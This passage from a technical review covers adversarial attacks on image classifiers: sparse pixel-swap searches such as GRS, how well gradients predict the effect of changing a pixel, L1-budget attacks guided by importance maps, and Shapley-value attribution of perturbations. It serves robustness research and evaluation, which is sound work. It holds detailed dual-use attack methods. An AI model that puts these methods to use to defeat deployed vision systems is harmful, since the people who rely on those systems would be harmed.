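For each channel, the formula compares raising the value to 1 with lowering it to 0 and takes the option with the larger predicted fall in the margin. Suppose a pixel has the colour (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and gradient entries (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2). Raising the first value to 1 should lower the margin by 0.24, and lowering the other two to 0 should lower it by 0.05 and 0.18. The add score is 0.47, and the predicted best colour is pure red. Unlike gradient size alone, the score accounts for how far each value can move.

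The drop score applies to a pixel j that the attack has already changed by v_j:

κⱼ = −Σ g_jc · v_jc

The drop score is the predicted rise in the margin if the attack restores the pixel's original colour, so a pixel with a low score should be a good one to restore. Apart from its sign, the score is the same product of gradient and change that Carlini and Wagner use to eliminate pixels in their L0 attack.

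### Why a full pixel change is hard to predict

Both scores assume that the gradient stays the same while the pixel changes. Yan and Lau derived a limit on the resulting error. Let λ be the fastest rate at which the gradient entries for a pixel can change as its colour changes, and let ‖v‖ be the L2 size of the colour change. By the time the pixel has covered a fraction t of the change, its gradient has shifted by at most λt‖v‖. Multiplying by ‖v‖ and averaging over the whole change gives

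|true effect − predicted effect| ≤ λ‖v‖²/2 ≤ λC/2

where C is the number of colour channels. An added pixel is certain to lower the margin only if its add score exceeds λC/2. To be certain that one pixel is better than another, the gap between their scores must exceed the sum of their two error limits.

The predicted effect grows in proportion to the size of the change, but the largest possible error grows with its square. For the pixel in the example, ‖v‖² is 1.70, so with λ = 1 the error could be as large as 0.85. The predicted fall is 0.47, so the actual change could be anywhere from a fall of 1.32 to a rise of 0.38. If each colour value could move by only 8 brightness levels, the predicted fall would be 0.019 and the largest error 0.0015, so the margin would certainly fall. Gradient scores are therefore more reliable for small changes spread over many pixels than for large changes to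 a few.

Yan and Lau did not estimate λ for real networks. They note that ReLU networks are only piecewise smooth, so the bound helps explain the measurements but cannot predict them.

### Predicted and measured effects

Yan and Lau took measurements on 12 CIFAR-10 and 5 ImageNet classifiers during the first 1,000 steps of the search, using pictures on which the attack had not yet succeeded. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the true effect. The correlation is 1 if the score puts the pixels in the right order, about 0 if the order is random, and negative if the order tends to be reversed.

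| Models | Add score | Drop score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, five trained against L∞ attacks | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, four trained against L2 attacks | 0.11 to 0.27 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, two trained against sparse attacks | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | −0.17 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, four robust | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

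The difference between the scores was clearest on the robust ImageNet models, where the drop score was a fairly good guide and the add score was nearly useless. But the add score was slightly or clearly better on four of the five CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ attacks, and two of those four had a drop-score correlation of only 0.07.

Part of the difference may come from which pixels each score ranks. On ImageNet, the add score ranks about 50,000 unchanged pixels, most of which have almost no effect, so small errors can scramble their order. The drop score ranks only the few dozen pixels that the search has selected, and their effects are probably larger and more varied.

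Even the highest-scoring pixels were poor choices on ImageNet. For a robust ResNet-18, adding one of the top 0.1% of pixels was predicted to lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.020. For a robust ResNet-50, the margin was predicted to fall by 0.079 but rose by 0.053. An attacker who took the top 0.1%, about 50 pixels, would have chosen pixels that usually made the attack worse when added one at a time. On two robust CIFAR-10 models, the top pixels lowered the margin, but only by 16% and 20% of the predicted amount.

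The errors came mainly from predicting the effect of each large change, not from interactions between the pixels in a swap. On every model, the effect of adding one pixel plus the effect of dropping another had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the effect of doing both.

The rankings probably reverse on the last two CIFAR-10 models, sAT and sTRADES, because of their training. Zhong and Liu trained both on examples from Sparse-PGD, which uses gradients to choose pixels, so the models may have learned to resist changes at the pixels a gradient-based method would choose.

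The gradient was more useful for choosing a new pixel's colour. There are eight extreme colours, so a random choice finds the best one 12.5% of the time. The gradient's choice was the best one 26% to 36% of the time on the nine CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ or L2 attacks, and 15% to 23% of the time on ImageNet. It did no better than chance on sAT and sTRADES.

Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, also found that location was the harder choice. They trained a model against a one-step version of Sparse-PGD. The model classified 90.4% of pictures correctly under that attack, compared with 77.5% of unaltered pictures, but sparse-AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. Scaling down the one-step perturbations never brought accuracy below 69%. Sparse-AutoAttack also changed a very different set of pixels, so they concluded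 that the one-step attack failed mainly because it changed the wrong ones.

### Five rules for using the gradient

Yan and Lau turned these measurements into five rules for GRS:

1. Keep a swap only if it lowers the true margin.
2. Follow the add score loosely when choosing new pixels.
3. Follow the drop score more closely when choosing pixels to restore.
4. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the gradient favours.
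5. Do not propose the same pixel again until a swap has succeeded.

GRS draws pixels at random with probabilities proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations a pixel's score lies above the average. (For restoring pixels, GRS reverses the sign of the drop score, so that pixels with low scores are more likely to be drawn.) A lower temperature T makes the draws follow the ranking more closely. A pixel two standard deviations above the average is 7.4 times as likely to be drawn as an average pixel when T = 1, but only 1.6 times as likely when T = 4. GRS uses T = 4 for adding and T = 1 for dropping.

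GRS replaces 80% of the changed pixels in each of its first steps. This share halves at fixed points until GRS swaps only one or two pixels per step.

Yan and Lau chose the temperatures partly by testing variants on two robust ResNet-50 models, with 500 ImageNet pictures that they did not use again. The table shows the percentage of pictures that the models still classified correctly when the attack could change 50 pixels, so a lower percentage means a stronger attack.

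| New pixels | Pixels to restore | Rule 5 | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | No | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| Random | Close to the drop score | No | 8.8% | 8.2% |
| Random | Close to the drop score | Yes | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Loosely by add score | Close to the drop score | Yes | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| Close to the add score | Close to the drop score | Yes | 13.0% | 11.0% |

Following the add score closely was worse than ignoring it. The other differences are small, since one percentage point is only five pictures, but they agree with the measured correlations. Even at a temperature of 4, sampling on ImageNet still favors a few pixels whose scores are far above the rest. On the robust ResNet-18, the top 1% of pixels received 24% of the probability. Rule 5 prevents the search from returning to the same few pixels after they have failed.

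*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), an older attack, uses gradients to rank the pixels in advance and visits them in that order. At each pixel, it tries the eight combinations of extreme changes and keeps the best. Yan and Lau restricted it to the first 20 pixels. It then failed on 48% to 69% of pictures across the nine CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ or L2 attacks, compared with 3% to 12% for GRS. Wang, Chang and colleagues did not design their attack for such a tight limit, but the test shows that the first 20 pixels were weak choices, even with the colours chosen by trial.

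### Why the true loss has to decide

The first rule mattered most. When Yan and Lau made GRS accept every candidate, the share of pictures it failed to break rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points on five CIFAR-10 configurations and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on the five ImageNet models. Removing the gradient from an earlier version of GRS raised that share by only 1.3 to 5.9 points on the same CIFAR-10 configurations.

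A simplified calculation from the same paper explains the size of the effect. Suppose that a picture has 1,024 pixels, that changing any of 50 helpful ones lowers the margin by the same amount, and that the attack may change 20 pixels and needs 10 of them to be helpful. If it draws 20 pixels at random each time, each attempt has at most a 1.4 in 100 million chance of success. If it swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only the swaps that lower the margin, it needs about 300 steps on average. Checking the loss lets the attack keep each helpful pixel while it looks for the next, even if the proposals contain no information about which pixels help.

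This offers a different explanation for the gradient masking that Zhong and Liu attributed to the limit on the number of pixels. On sTRADES, GRS left 58.0% of pictures unbroken, but it left 87.2% unbroken when it accepted every candidate. Sparse-PGD, which also accepts every step, left 80.5% in its better version. Both versions of GRS have the same pixel limit, so the limit alone cannot explain the gap between their results.

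However, the experiment does not show how much Sparse-PGD would gain from checking the loss. On all five CIFAR-10 configurations, GRS without the check was weaker than Sparse-PGD, in one case by 24.4% to 5.8%. The random proposals in GRS produce many bad candidates, so GRS probably depends on the check more than Sparse-PGD would.

The choice of colour had the next clearest effect. Replacing the gradient's colours with random extreme ones made the earlier version 0.9 to 2.5 points worse, and the loss was statistically significant in all five configurations. Choosing the pixels at random made it 0.5 to 1.3 points worse, and the loss was significant in three. This fits the finding that the gradient is a more reliable guide to how to change a pixel than to which pixel to change.

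### Comparison with sparse-AutoAttack

Yan and Lau compared GRS with the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble on 18 main settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet. GRS was stronger than the ensemble or within one percentage point of it on 17. It was significantly stronger on eight, and on nine the difference was not statistically significant. The table gives the percentage of images left unbroken on six settings, where the attacks could change 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet.

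| Model | Better Sparse-PGD version | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
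| ImageNet, robust transformer | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

GRS was more than a percentage point weaker than the ensemble only in the second row. The ensemble was also stronger on the ordinary ResNet-50 when attacks could change 100 pixels, leaving 0.3% of images unbroken compared with 0.9% for GRS.

GRS needs less computation than the ensemble. If a forward pass counts as one unit and a backward pass as two, a step of GRS or Sparse-PGD takes three units and a step of Sparse-RS takes one. Running all three members of the ensemble therefore takes up to seven units per step, compared with three for GRS. On one graphics processor, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, while the ensemble's members took 527 to 699 seconds when each ran on every picture.

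On sTRADES, GRS broke significantly more pictures than Sparse-RS, even though the add and drop scores rank pixels in the wrong direction and the gradient's choice of colour is no better than chance. Yan and Lau leave this as an open question. They measured single swaps early in the search, so they could have missed a benefit that builds up over many steps.

A picture that survives all these attacks may still have an adversarial example. On sTRADES, GRS and sparse-AutoAttack together left 56.3% of pictures unbroken, fewer than either attack alone. Proving that none exists is possible only for small networks and few pixels, because even a 28 × 28 picture has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) rules out many sets at once by calculating a lower limit on the margin. At five pixels, it proved robustness in 87.2% of the candidate cases for small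 fully connected networks and 85.9% for small convolutional ones.

### What the scores mean for pruning

GRS always changes k pixels and gives them extreme colours, so it does not prune finished attacks. But each time it restores a pixel, it has to choose which one, as a pruning method does. The next table shows Yan and Lau's measurements of the average rise in the margin when the attack restores one changed pixel, chosen either at random or by the drop score with T = 1. A smaller rise is better for the attacker.

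| Model | Random pixel | Chosen by drop score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-18 | 0.051 | 0.032 | −37% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.133 | 0.111 | −17% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 0.263 | 0.238 | −10% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 0.267 | 0.263 | −1% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 0.322 | 0.438 | +36% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 0.221 | 0.336 | +52% |

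A gradient score can thus be more useful for choosing which pixels to remove than which to add. On the robust ImageNet models, using it to choose removals avoids over a third of the damage that random removal causes. On some CIFAR-10 models, it avoids almost none. On the two models trained against sparse attacks, it tends to select for removal the pixels most important to the attack, so random pruning would be better.

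An attacker cannot tell from the scores alone which of these cases applies, but can find out by restoring a few pixels and measuring the margin. GreedyFool's reducing stage runs this check after every deletion. A method that removes a fixed share of features by score has no protection against a reversed ranking.

Two differences limit how far these figures apply to pruning. Yan and Lau measured the scores while the model still classified the picture correctly, whereas pruning usually starts after the attack has succeeded, when the gradient may be different. They also let pixels take any colour, so the changes could be large. Their error bound suggests predictions should be more accurate when each change is small, so the drop score may work better on the faint perturbations that pruning is meant to make less visible, though the experiments do not test this.

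## Spending a fixed perturbation budget by importance

An attacker can also fix the total amount of change, or budget, and choose how to distribute it across the picture. In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) gave an attack a map of the picture's most influential locations and a reward for placing more of the change there. Their method fooled models on more pictures than three standard attacks with the same budget, across all ten pairs of robust model and dataset tested. An older attack designed for this kind of budget performed better than theirs.

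### A shared budget and a cap at each location

A perturbation δ of a picture x with D colour values has to meet three conditions:

- the average of |δᵢ| is at most 4/255
- |δᵢ| is at most Eᵢ for every value i
- every value of x + δ stays between 0 and 1

The first condition is an L1 budget that all the values share. For example, the attack may change every value by 4 brightness levels, or a third of them by 12. The second condition caps the change at each location. Shirian and Vadaei drew the caps at random around 12 levels, with a standard deviation of about 2, regardless of importance, and gave a pixel's three colour values the same cap. With these caps, an attack that uses its whole budget must change roughly a third of the picture or more.

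Only the L1 distortion is fixed here. Changing a third of the values by 12 levels instead of all of them by 4 leaves L1 the same but makes L2 73% larger.

### The importance map and the reward

The map comes from the gradient of the correct class's score at the original picture. For each pixel, the attack averages the absolute gradient values across the three colour channels. It then caps these averages at their 99.5th percentile, keeps them between 0.05 and 8, and scales them so that their mean is 1. The resulting map M stays the same throughout the attack.

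The attack maximises the cross-entropy plus λ times a reward:

R = (1/(D·b)) · Σ (Mᵢ − 1) · |δᵢ|

Here b is the average budget, 4/255. A larger change raises the reward where importance is above average and lowers it where importance is below average. Shirian and Vadaei set λ to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.2 for ImageNet, after trying five values on 100 separate pictures from each dataset.

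Suppose a picture has three locations with importance 1.6, 1.2 and 0.2. The budget is an average of 4 levels per location, or 12 in total.

| Changes, in levels | Total | Reward using M | Reward using M − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

If the mean is not subtracted, doubling every change is enough to increase the attack's reward. Subtracting the mean makes the reward for an even perturbation zero at any size, so the attack has to move budget towards the first two locations to get a reward.

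Once the budget is used up, the two rewards differ only by a constant, so they favour the same allocation. But they can still produce different steps, because the attack follows the sign of the gradient. Suppose the three changes start at 4, 4, 4 and the reward alone determines the next step, which moves each change by 1 level. With M, all three changes grow to 5, and the projection onto the L1 budget subtracts 1 from each, which restores the starting point. With M − 1, the changes become 5, 5, 3, and the projection subtracts a third of a level from each, giving 4.67, 4.67, 2.67. The total is still 12, but about 1.33 levels have moved from the third change to the first two.

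*MS-GAGA* (2025) describes a more direct way to use such a map, multiplying each pixel's signed step by the size of its gradient. Pixels with small gradients then barely change, whereas the reward does not restrict which locations can change.

### APGD, PMA and AutoAttack

Shirian and Vadaei compared their method with three refinements of PGD. Two of them use Auto-PGD (APGD), which *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced so that users need not choose a step length. APGD starts with long steps. At set checkpoints, it halves the step length if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best picture found so far.

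APGD-CE maximises the cross-entropy. APGD-DLR divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest class scores, which protects against vanishing gradients much as LAFEAT's rescaling does. The third baseline, the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), maximises the highest wrong-class probability minus the correct-class probability (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*).

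APGD is also the core of AutoAttack, the ensemble that Yu and colleagues compared with LAFEAT. AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. A picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. In 2020, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack on 49 defended models that had no random components. They measured lower accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13.

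AutoAttack still determines the rankings of RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, but newer combinations of attacks can be stronger. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built ensembles of attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the model. Under the L1 norm, their ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of 13 models with 4,000 passes through the network per picture, and on all 13 with 12,000. They also found that changing AutoAttack's distortion limit reordered nearly every defence in the ranking.

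### Higher success with the same L1 budget

Each attack in Shirian and Vadaei's comparison ran once for 50 steps, on the same images and with the same budget and caps. For each model, the table shows the best baseline's success rate, the guided attack's success rate, and the share of the guided attack's total change that fell in the most important tenth of locations.

| Dataset | Model | Best baseline | Guided attack | Share in top tenth |
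|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-94-16 | 10.3% | 18.0% | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 12.8% | 20.3% | 29.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | XCiT-S12 | 17.0% | 22.5% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 28.4% | 35.4% | 25.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | XCiT-S12 | 30.8% | 33.4% | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 25.4% | 32.5% | 26.2% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 27.0% | 42.9% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | Peng and colleagues' network | 37.2% | 54.9% | 20.8% |
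| ImageNet | ViT-B | 34.1% | 44.0% | 19.4% |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 28.2% | 36.0% | 19.2% |

The ten gains range from 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points, and all are statistically significant. The guided attack used slightly less of the L1 budget than the baselines, so a larger total change cannot explain the gains.

The baselines put about 11% of their change in the most important tenth of locations, barely more than the 10% that an even spread would give, though none of them was designed for a shared L1 budget. The guided attack raised this share to between 19.2% and 30.4%. Each location's change is capped at about 12 levels and the budget averages 4 levels per location, so a tenth of the locations can take only about 30% of the budget. The attack nearly reached that limit on two of the CIFAR-10 models.

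The largest gains came on ImageNet, where the share rose least, so concentrating the perturbation more does not reliably make an attack stronger. The guided attack also altered the images more by other measures. On ImageNet, its average LPIPS was 0.051, compared with about 0.042 for each baseline.

### Uneven spending and correct importance

The attack might benefit from the map's information or just from distributing its perturbation budget unevenly. Shirian and Vadaei separated these effects by changing the map, using 1,000 images from each CIFAR dataset and 500 from ImageNet. The first three numeric columns give success rates.

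| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Share in top tenth, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% | 10.7% |
| Mean not subtracted | 3.9% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 10.3% |
| Random map | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 13.7% |
| Reversed map | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% | 8.2% |
| Smoothed map | 17.6% | 34.4% | 36.2% | 24.7% |
| True map | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% | 29.1% |

A random map added 4.0 to 5.2 points, and the true map added another 5.4 to 9.7. Uneven allocation alone therefore accounts for roughly a third to two fifths of the total gain. Smoothing the map preserved most of the benefit, so the attack depends mainly on identifying important regions rather than individual pixels.

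The benefit of a random map is surprising because, in a linear model, distributing the perturbation unevenly gains nothing on average if the distribution is unrelated to the features' effects. But the random map also raised the share of the perturbation in the most important tenth. This may be because of the penalty on changes at locations with a map value below 1. The penalty pulls these changes towards zero unless the classifier's gradient is strong enough to counteract it, so even a random map could help the attack keep its most useful changes. A uniform penalty with no map would test this explanation, but Shirian and Vadaei did not try one.

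The same mechanism may explain why the reversed map was no worse than a random one on CIFAR-10. The reversed map was also a weak test on ImageNet because it barely moved the budget away from the most important locations. The most important tenth received 10.4% of the budget, compared with 10.5% without a map.

Not subtracting the mean was worse than using no map, and the share stayed near 10%, as the three-location example suggests. Rewarding growth in every change also makes it harder for a pixel to switch from brighter to darker. Since the attack starts from random changes, this could leave many pixels changed in the wrong direction.

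Too much guidance also lowers the success rate. On CIFAR-10, success peaked at 20.6% with λ = 0.35 and fell to 14.7% with λ = 1, although the share of the perturbation in the most important tenth kept rising. The map helped with all four losses that Shirian and Vadaei tried, so the benefit is not specific to cross-entropy. Replacing one attack step with the gradient calculation for the map left the success rates unchanged, so extra computation does not explain the benefit.

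### A stronger attack for L1 budgets

Shirian and Vadaei acknowledge that L1-APGD, adapted to their caps, is stronger than their method. Croce and Hein (2021) designed L1-APGD for L1 budgets in *Mind the Box*. At each step, it changes only the values with the largest current gradient entries, starting with 20% of all values. At regular intervals, it resets this number to two thirds as many as the best perturbation so far changed. It also projects exactly onto the set of perturbations that satisfy both the L1 budget and the valid range. Earlier attacks applied these two limits one after the other, which could leave part of the budget unused.

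| Model | Guided attack | Adapted L1-APGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 18.0% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 36.0% | 69.0% |

L1-APGD also chooses values by importance, but it recomputes the gradient as the picture changes. A map computed from the original picture can become outdated, and pixel-level gradient rankings are often unreliable even before the picture changes. The two attacks also use different step rules, so the table does not show how much updating the map would help.

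Without caps, L1-APGD fooled the CIFAR-10 model on 84.0% of pictures with a total L1 budget of 12, while the guided attack fooled it on 18.0% with a budget of 48. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so the guided attack missed available adversarial examples for at least 66% of the pictures.

### Limiting changes during the attack or afterwards

L1 attacks tend to make a few large changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether the attacks need such large changes. They kept the total budget fixed and lowered the cap on the change to each value in steps, from no cap to 2 brightness levels. On ordinary models, all 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset kept at least 95% of their uncapped success with a cap of 32 levels or less.

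Results varied more across robust models. On two XCiT models trained against L∞ attacks, L1-APGD lost more than 5% of its successes under every cap. Large changes therefore seem more important against some robust models, although another L1 attack, SLIDE, lost no more than 5% under at least one cap on each model.

The experiment also compared two ways to impose a limit of 16 levels in attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. L1-APGD succeeded on 92.2% of pictures when the limit applied throughout the attack, but on only 46.7% when Shirian and colleagues clipped the finished perturbations. For FMN, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, the figures were 91.9% and 3.8%. Clipping probably hurt FMN so much because a perturbation that barely crosses the decision boundary has almost no surplus to remove. When the limit applies during the attack, the optimiser can move the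 lost change elsewhere.

### DI-AA, an older attack guided by explanations

*DI-AA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) scores input values using deep Taylor decomposition, a method for explaining a classifier's output. The method starts with the correct class's score and works backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that feed into it. Every input value gets a share of zero or more, and the shares are meant to add up to the original score.

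DI-AA sorts the input values by these shares and makes them available to the attack one at a time, highest first. After each addition, it takes up to 17 gradient steps on CIFAR-10 to minimise

Z(x′) + c · ‖x′ − x‖₂

where Z is the correct class's score and x′ the attacked picture. The second term keeps the change small. The attack stops when the model makes a mistake. Unlike GreedyFool, it never goes back to remove values that have become unnecessary.

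The table gives 2021 results for two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one ordinary and one trained with the TRADES defence. Stronger sparse attacks now exist, so these results are of historical interest.

| Attack | Ordinary model: success | Values changed | L2 | TRADES model: success | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI-AA | 99.94% | 486 | 1.57 | 100% | 5.48 |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 3,066 | 1.32 | 98.46% | 6.20 |
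| Carlini and Wagner's | 99.98% | 3,072 | 0.14 | 99.99% | 0.89 |

DI-AA changed about a sixth of the values, but its L2 distance on the ordinary model was 11 times that of Carlini and Wagner's attack. AutoAttack is a poor baseline for distortion because its APGD attacks, like PGD, do not minimise distortion. On the TRADES model, AutoAttack's changes averaged about 28 brightness levels per value, so its limit on the change per value must have been well above the usual 8. In Li and colleagues' later test on a different CIFAR-10 network, GreedyFool changed as many values as DI-AA with about a third of the L2 distance.

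Wang and colleagues did not try a random order or a plain gradient ranking, so their results do not show whether the explanation helped choose better values. Later work also weakened the case for deep Taylor decomposition, which requires a reference point for each layer. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, proved that if these points stay constant for small changes to the layer's input, the result takes much the same form as multiplying the gradient by the input. If the points vary with the input, the method can justify any explanation. Some of its standard rules produce the same map even after the network's last layer is randomised, so a ranking based on them could reflect the structure of the picture more than the classifier's decision.

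## Sharing out credit for an attack with Shapley values

Scoring each change to a picture separately can fail because the changes work together. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward among players, averages a change's effect over every combination of the other changes. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used it to compare where an attack changes a picture most with where the changes matter most. These places were usually the same for attacks that minimise L2 but not for L∞ attacks, which suggests that pruning by size works poorly for L∞ perturbations.

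### Two changes that work only together

Suppose that a model classifies a picture correctly with a margin of 2, and that an attacker changes two features by a and b, each between 0 and 1. The margin becomes

2 − 3 · max(0, a + b − 1)

This can happen if a unit inside the network stays off until its total input passes a threshold. With both changes at 1, the margin is −1 and the attack succeeds. Either change alone leaves the margin at 2, so testing the changes one at a time gives each a score of zero, as does the gradient at the original picture. Deleting either change from the full attack raises the margin by 3 and makes the attack fail. The two deletion scores add up to 6, although the full attack lowered the margin by only 3.

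Let v(S) be the fall in the margin when the attacker makes only the changes in the set S. With n changes in all, the Shapley value of change i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], with the sum over all sets S that leave out i

This is the same as making the changes one at a time in every possible order and averaging what change i adds. In the example, each change adds 0 when made first and 3 when made second, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5. Together they account for the full fall of 3.

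The Shapley value is the only rule for sharing credit that has all four of the following properties. The credits add up to the total reward. Interchangeable players get equal credit. A player that always adds the same amount gets that amount as credit. When two games are combined into one, each player's credit is the sum of its credits in the two games.

But equal credit can hide an important difference in how the changes combine. Suppose instead that the two changes are duplicates, so that either one alone lowers the margin by 3 and both together still lower it by 3.

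| Pair | Effect of one change alone | Effect of deleting one change | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners, which work only together | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Duplicates | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

An attacker can safely delete one of two perturbations that duplicate each other, but neither of two that only work together. Shapley values do not distinguish these two cases, so a pruning method based on them would still have to test the attack after each deletion.

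### A region's share of the distortion

*Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) applies the Shapley value to the distortion that an attack needs. It divides each picture into an 8 × 8 grid and treats the 64 regions as players. The distortion for a set of regions is the L2 or L∞ size of the perturbation that the attack finds when it may change only those regions. A region's importance is its share of the drop in distortion as the attack gains access to the whole picture.

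An attack that isn't allowed to change any pixels can't succeed, so it has no cost to use as a baseline. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore added a border that makes the image a sixth wider and taller, and used the cost of attacking only the border as the baseline.

Suppose a picture has only two regions, and the attack needs a distortion of 10 if it can change only the border, 4 if it can also change region A, 5 if it can also change region B, and 3 if it can change both. Adding region A reduces the distortion by 6 if A is added first and by 2 if it is added after B, so its importance is the average, 4. Adding region B reduces the distortion by 5 if B is added first and by 1 if it is added after A, so its importance is 3. The two values add up to 7, the full drop in distortion from 10 to 3.

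The attack starts from scratch for each set of regions, so the remaining regions can compensate for an excluded one. Excluding region A from the full attack therefore raises the distortion by only 2, half of A's importance score. The Shapley value also counts how much a region helps when few others are available. But an attacker pruning a nearly complete perturbation needs to know how much the region helps when most of the others remain.

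With 64 regions there are 2⁶⁴ sets, or about 18 billion billion, and each would need its own attack. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore estimated the averages from a random sample of sets.

### Where L2 and L∞ attacks agree

They used Carlini and Wagner's attack for L2 and the basic iterative method for L∞, both aimed at a chosen wrong class. To compare two maps of the same picture, they scaled each map from 0 to 1, took the smaller and the larger value in each region, and divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones, so identical maps score 1. In each cell of the table, the left figure is the overlap between the two attacks' importance maps, and the right figure is the overlap between the sizes of their changes.

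| Network | CelebA (faces) | CUB200-2011 (birds) | Pascal VOC (various objects) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.53 | 0.74 / 0.58 | 0.74 / 0.57 |
| VGG-16 | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.69 / 0.47 | 0.74 / 0.49 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.76 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.54 | 0.71 / 0.55 |

The importance maps overlapped more in all 12 combinations. Each figure averages only ten pictures, but the gap is well beyond its standard error in every combination except AlexNet on faces. The two attacks therefore seem to depend on similar regions even though they distribute their changes differently.

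The overlap scores depend partly on how the values in each map are distributed. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 would score about 0.5, so the sizes of the changes overlap little more than they would by chance. If both maps' values were spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, unrelated maps would score 0.8. The score of about 0.7 for importance could therefore partly reflect the distribution of values. Shuffling the regions of one map and measuring the overlap again would show how much.

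Wang, Lin and colleagues looked at example pictures to compare the size of the changes in each region with the region's importance. For L2 attacks, the regions with the largest changes were usually also the most important. For L∞ attacks, the maps of size and importance usually differed. In one photograph of a girl, the L∞ changes covered the whole picture evenly, while the important regions were mostly on the face.

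The linear model explains this pattern. The best L2 perturbation is proportional to the gradient, but an L∞ attack can move every pixel to the limit without increasing the L∞ norm, so the size of a pixel's change carries almost no information about its effect.

Wang, Lin and colleagues did not prune any attacks, but their results suggest how pruning might work. Removing the smallest changes, as GreedyFool does, should be a reasonable start when the sizes follow the gradient. For a signed-gradient attack such as PGD, this would be close to removing changes at random. An attacker could instead rerun the attack under an L2 penalty and use the resulting sizes to choose regions, since the important regions were similar for both attacks. This inference is weaker for single pixels, because the evidence is about regions that each cover a 64th of the picture.

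### Choosing pixels by their Shapley values

*Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein, 2026) presents an attack based directly on approximate Shapley values. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate how much each input value contributed to a model's output. Here, they estimate contributions to the classification of the original picture, not to the success of an attack.

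The attack selects very dark or very bright colour values whose credit φ is at least two standard deviations from zero. It then moves each one towards the middle of the range by an amount proportional to |φ|. Mollard and colleagues found that values near the middle tend to have little influence on the output. They argue that pixels which count against the correct class should move towards black or white to strengthen their effect, but their formula moves these pixels towards the middle too.

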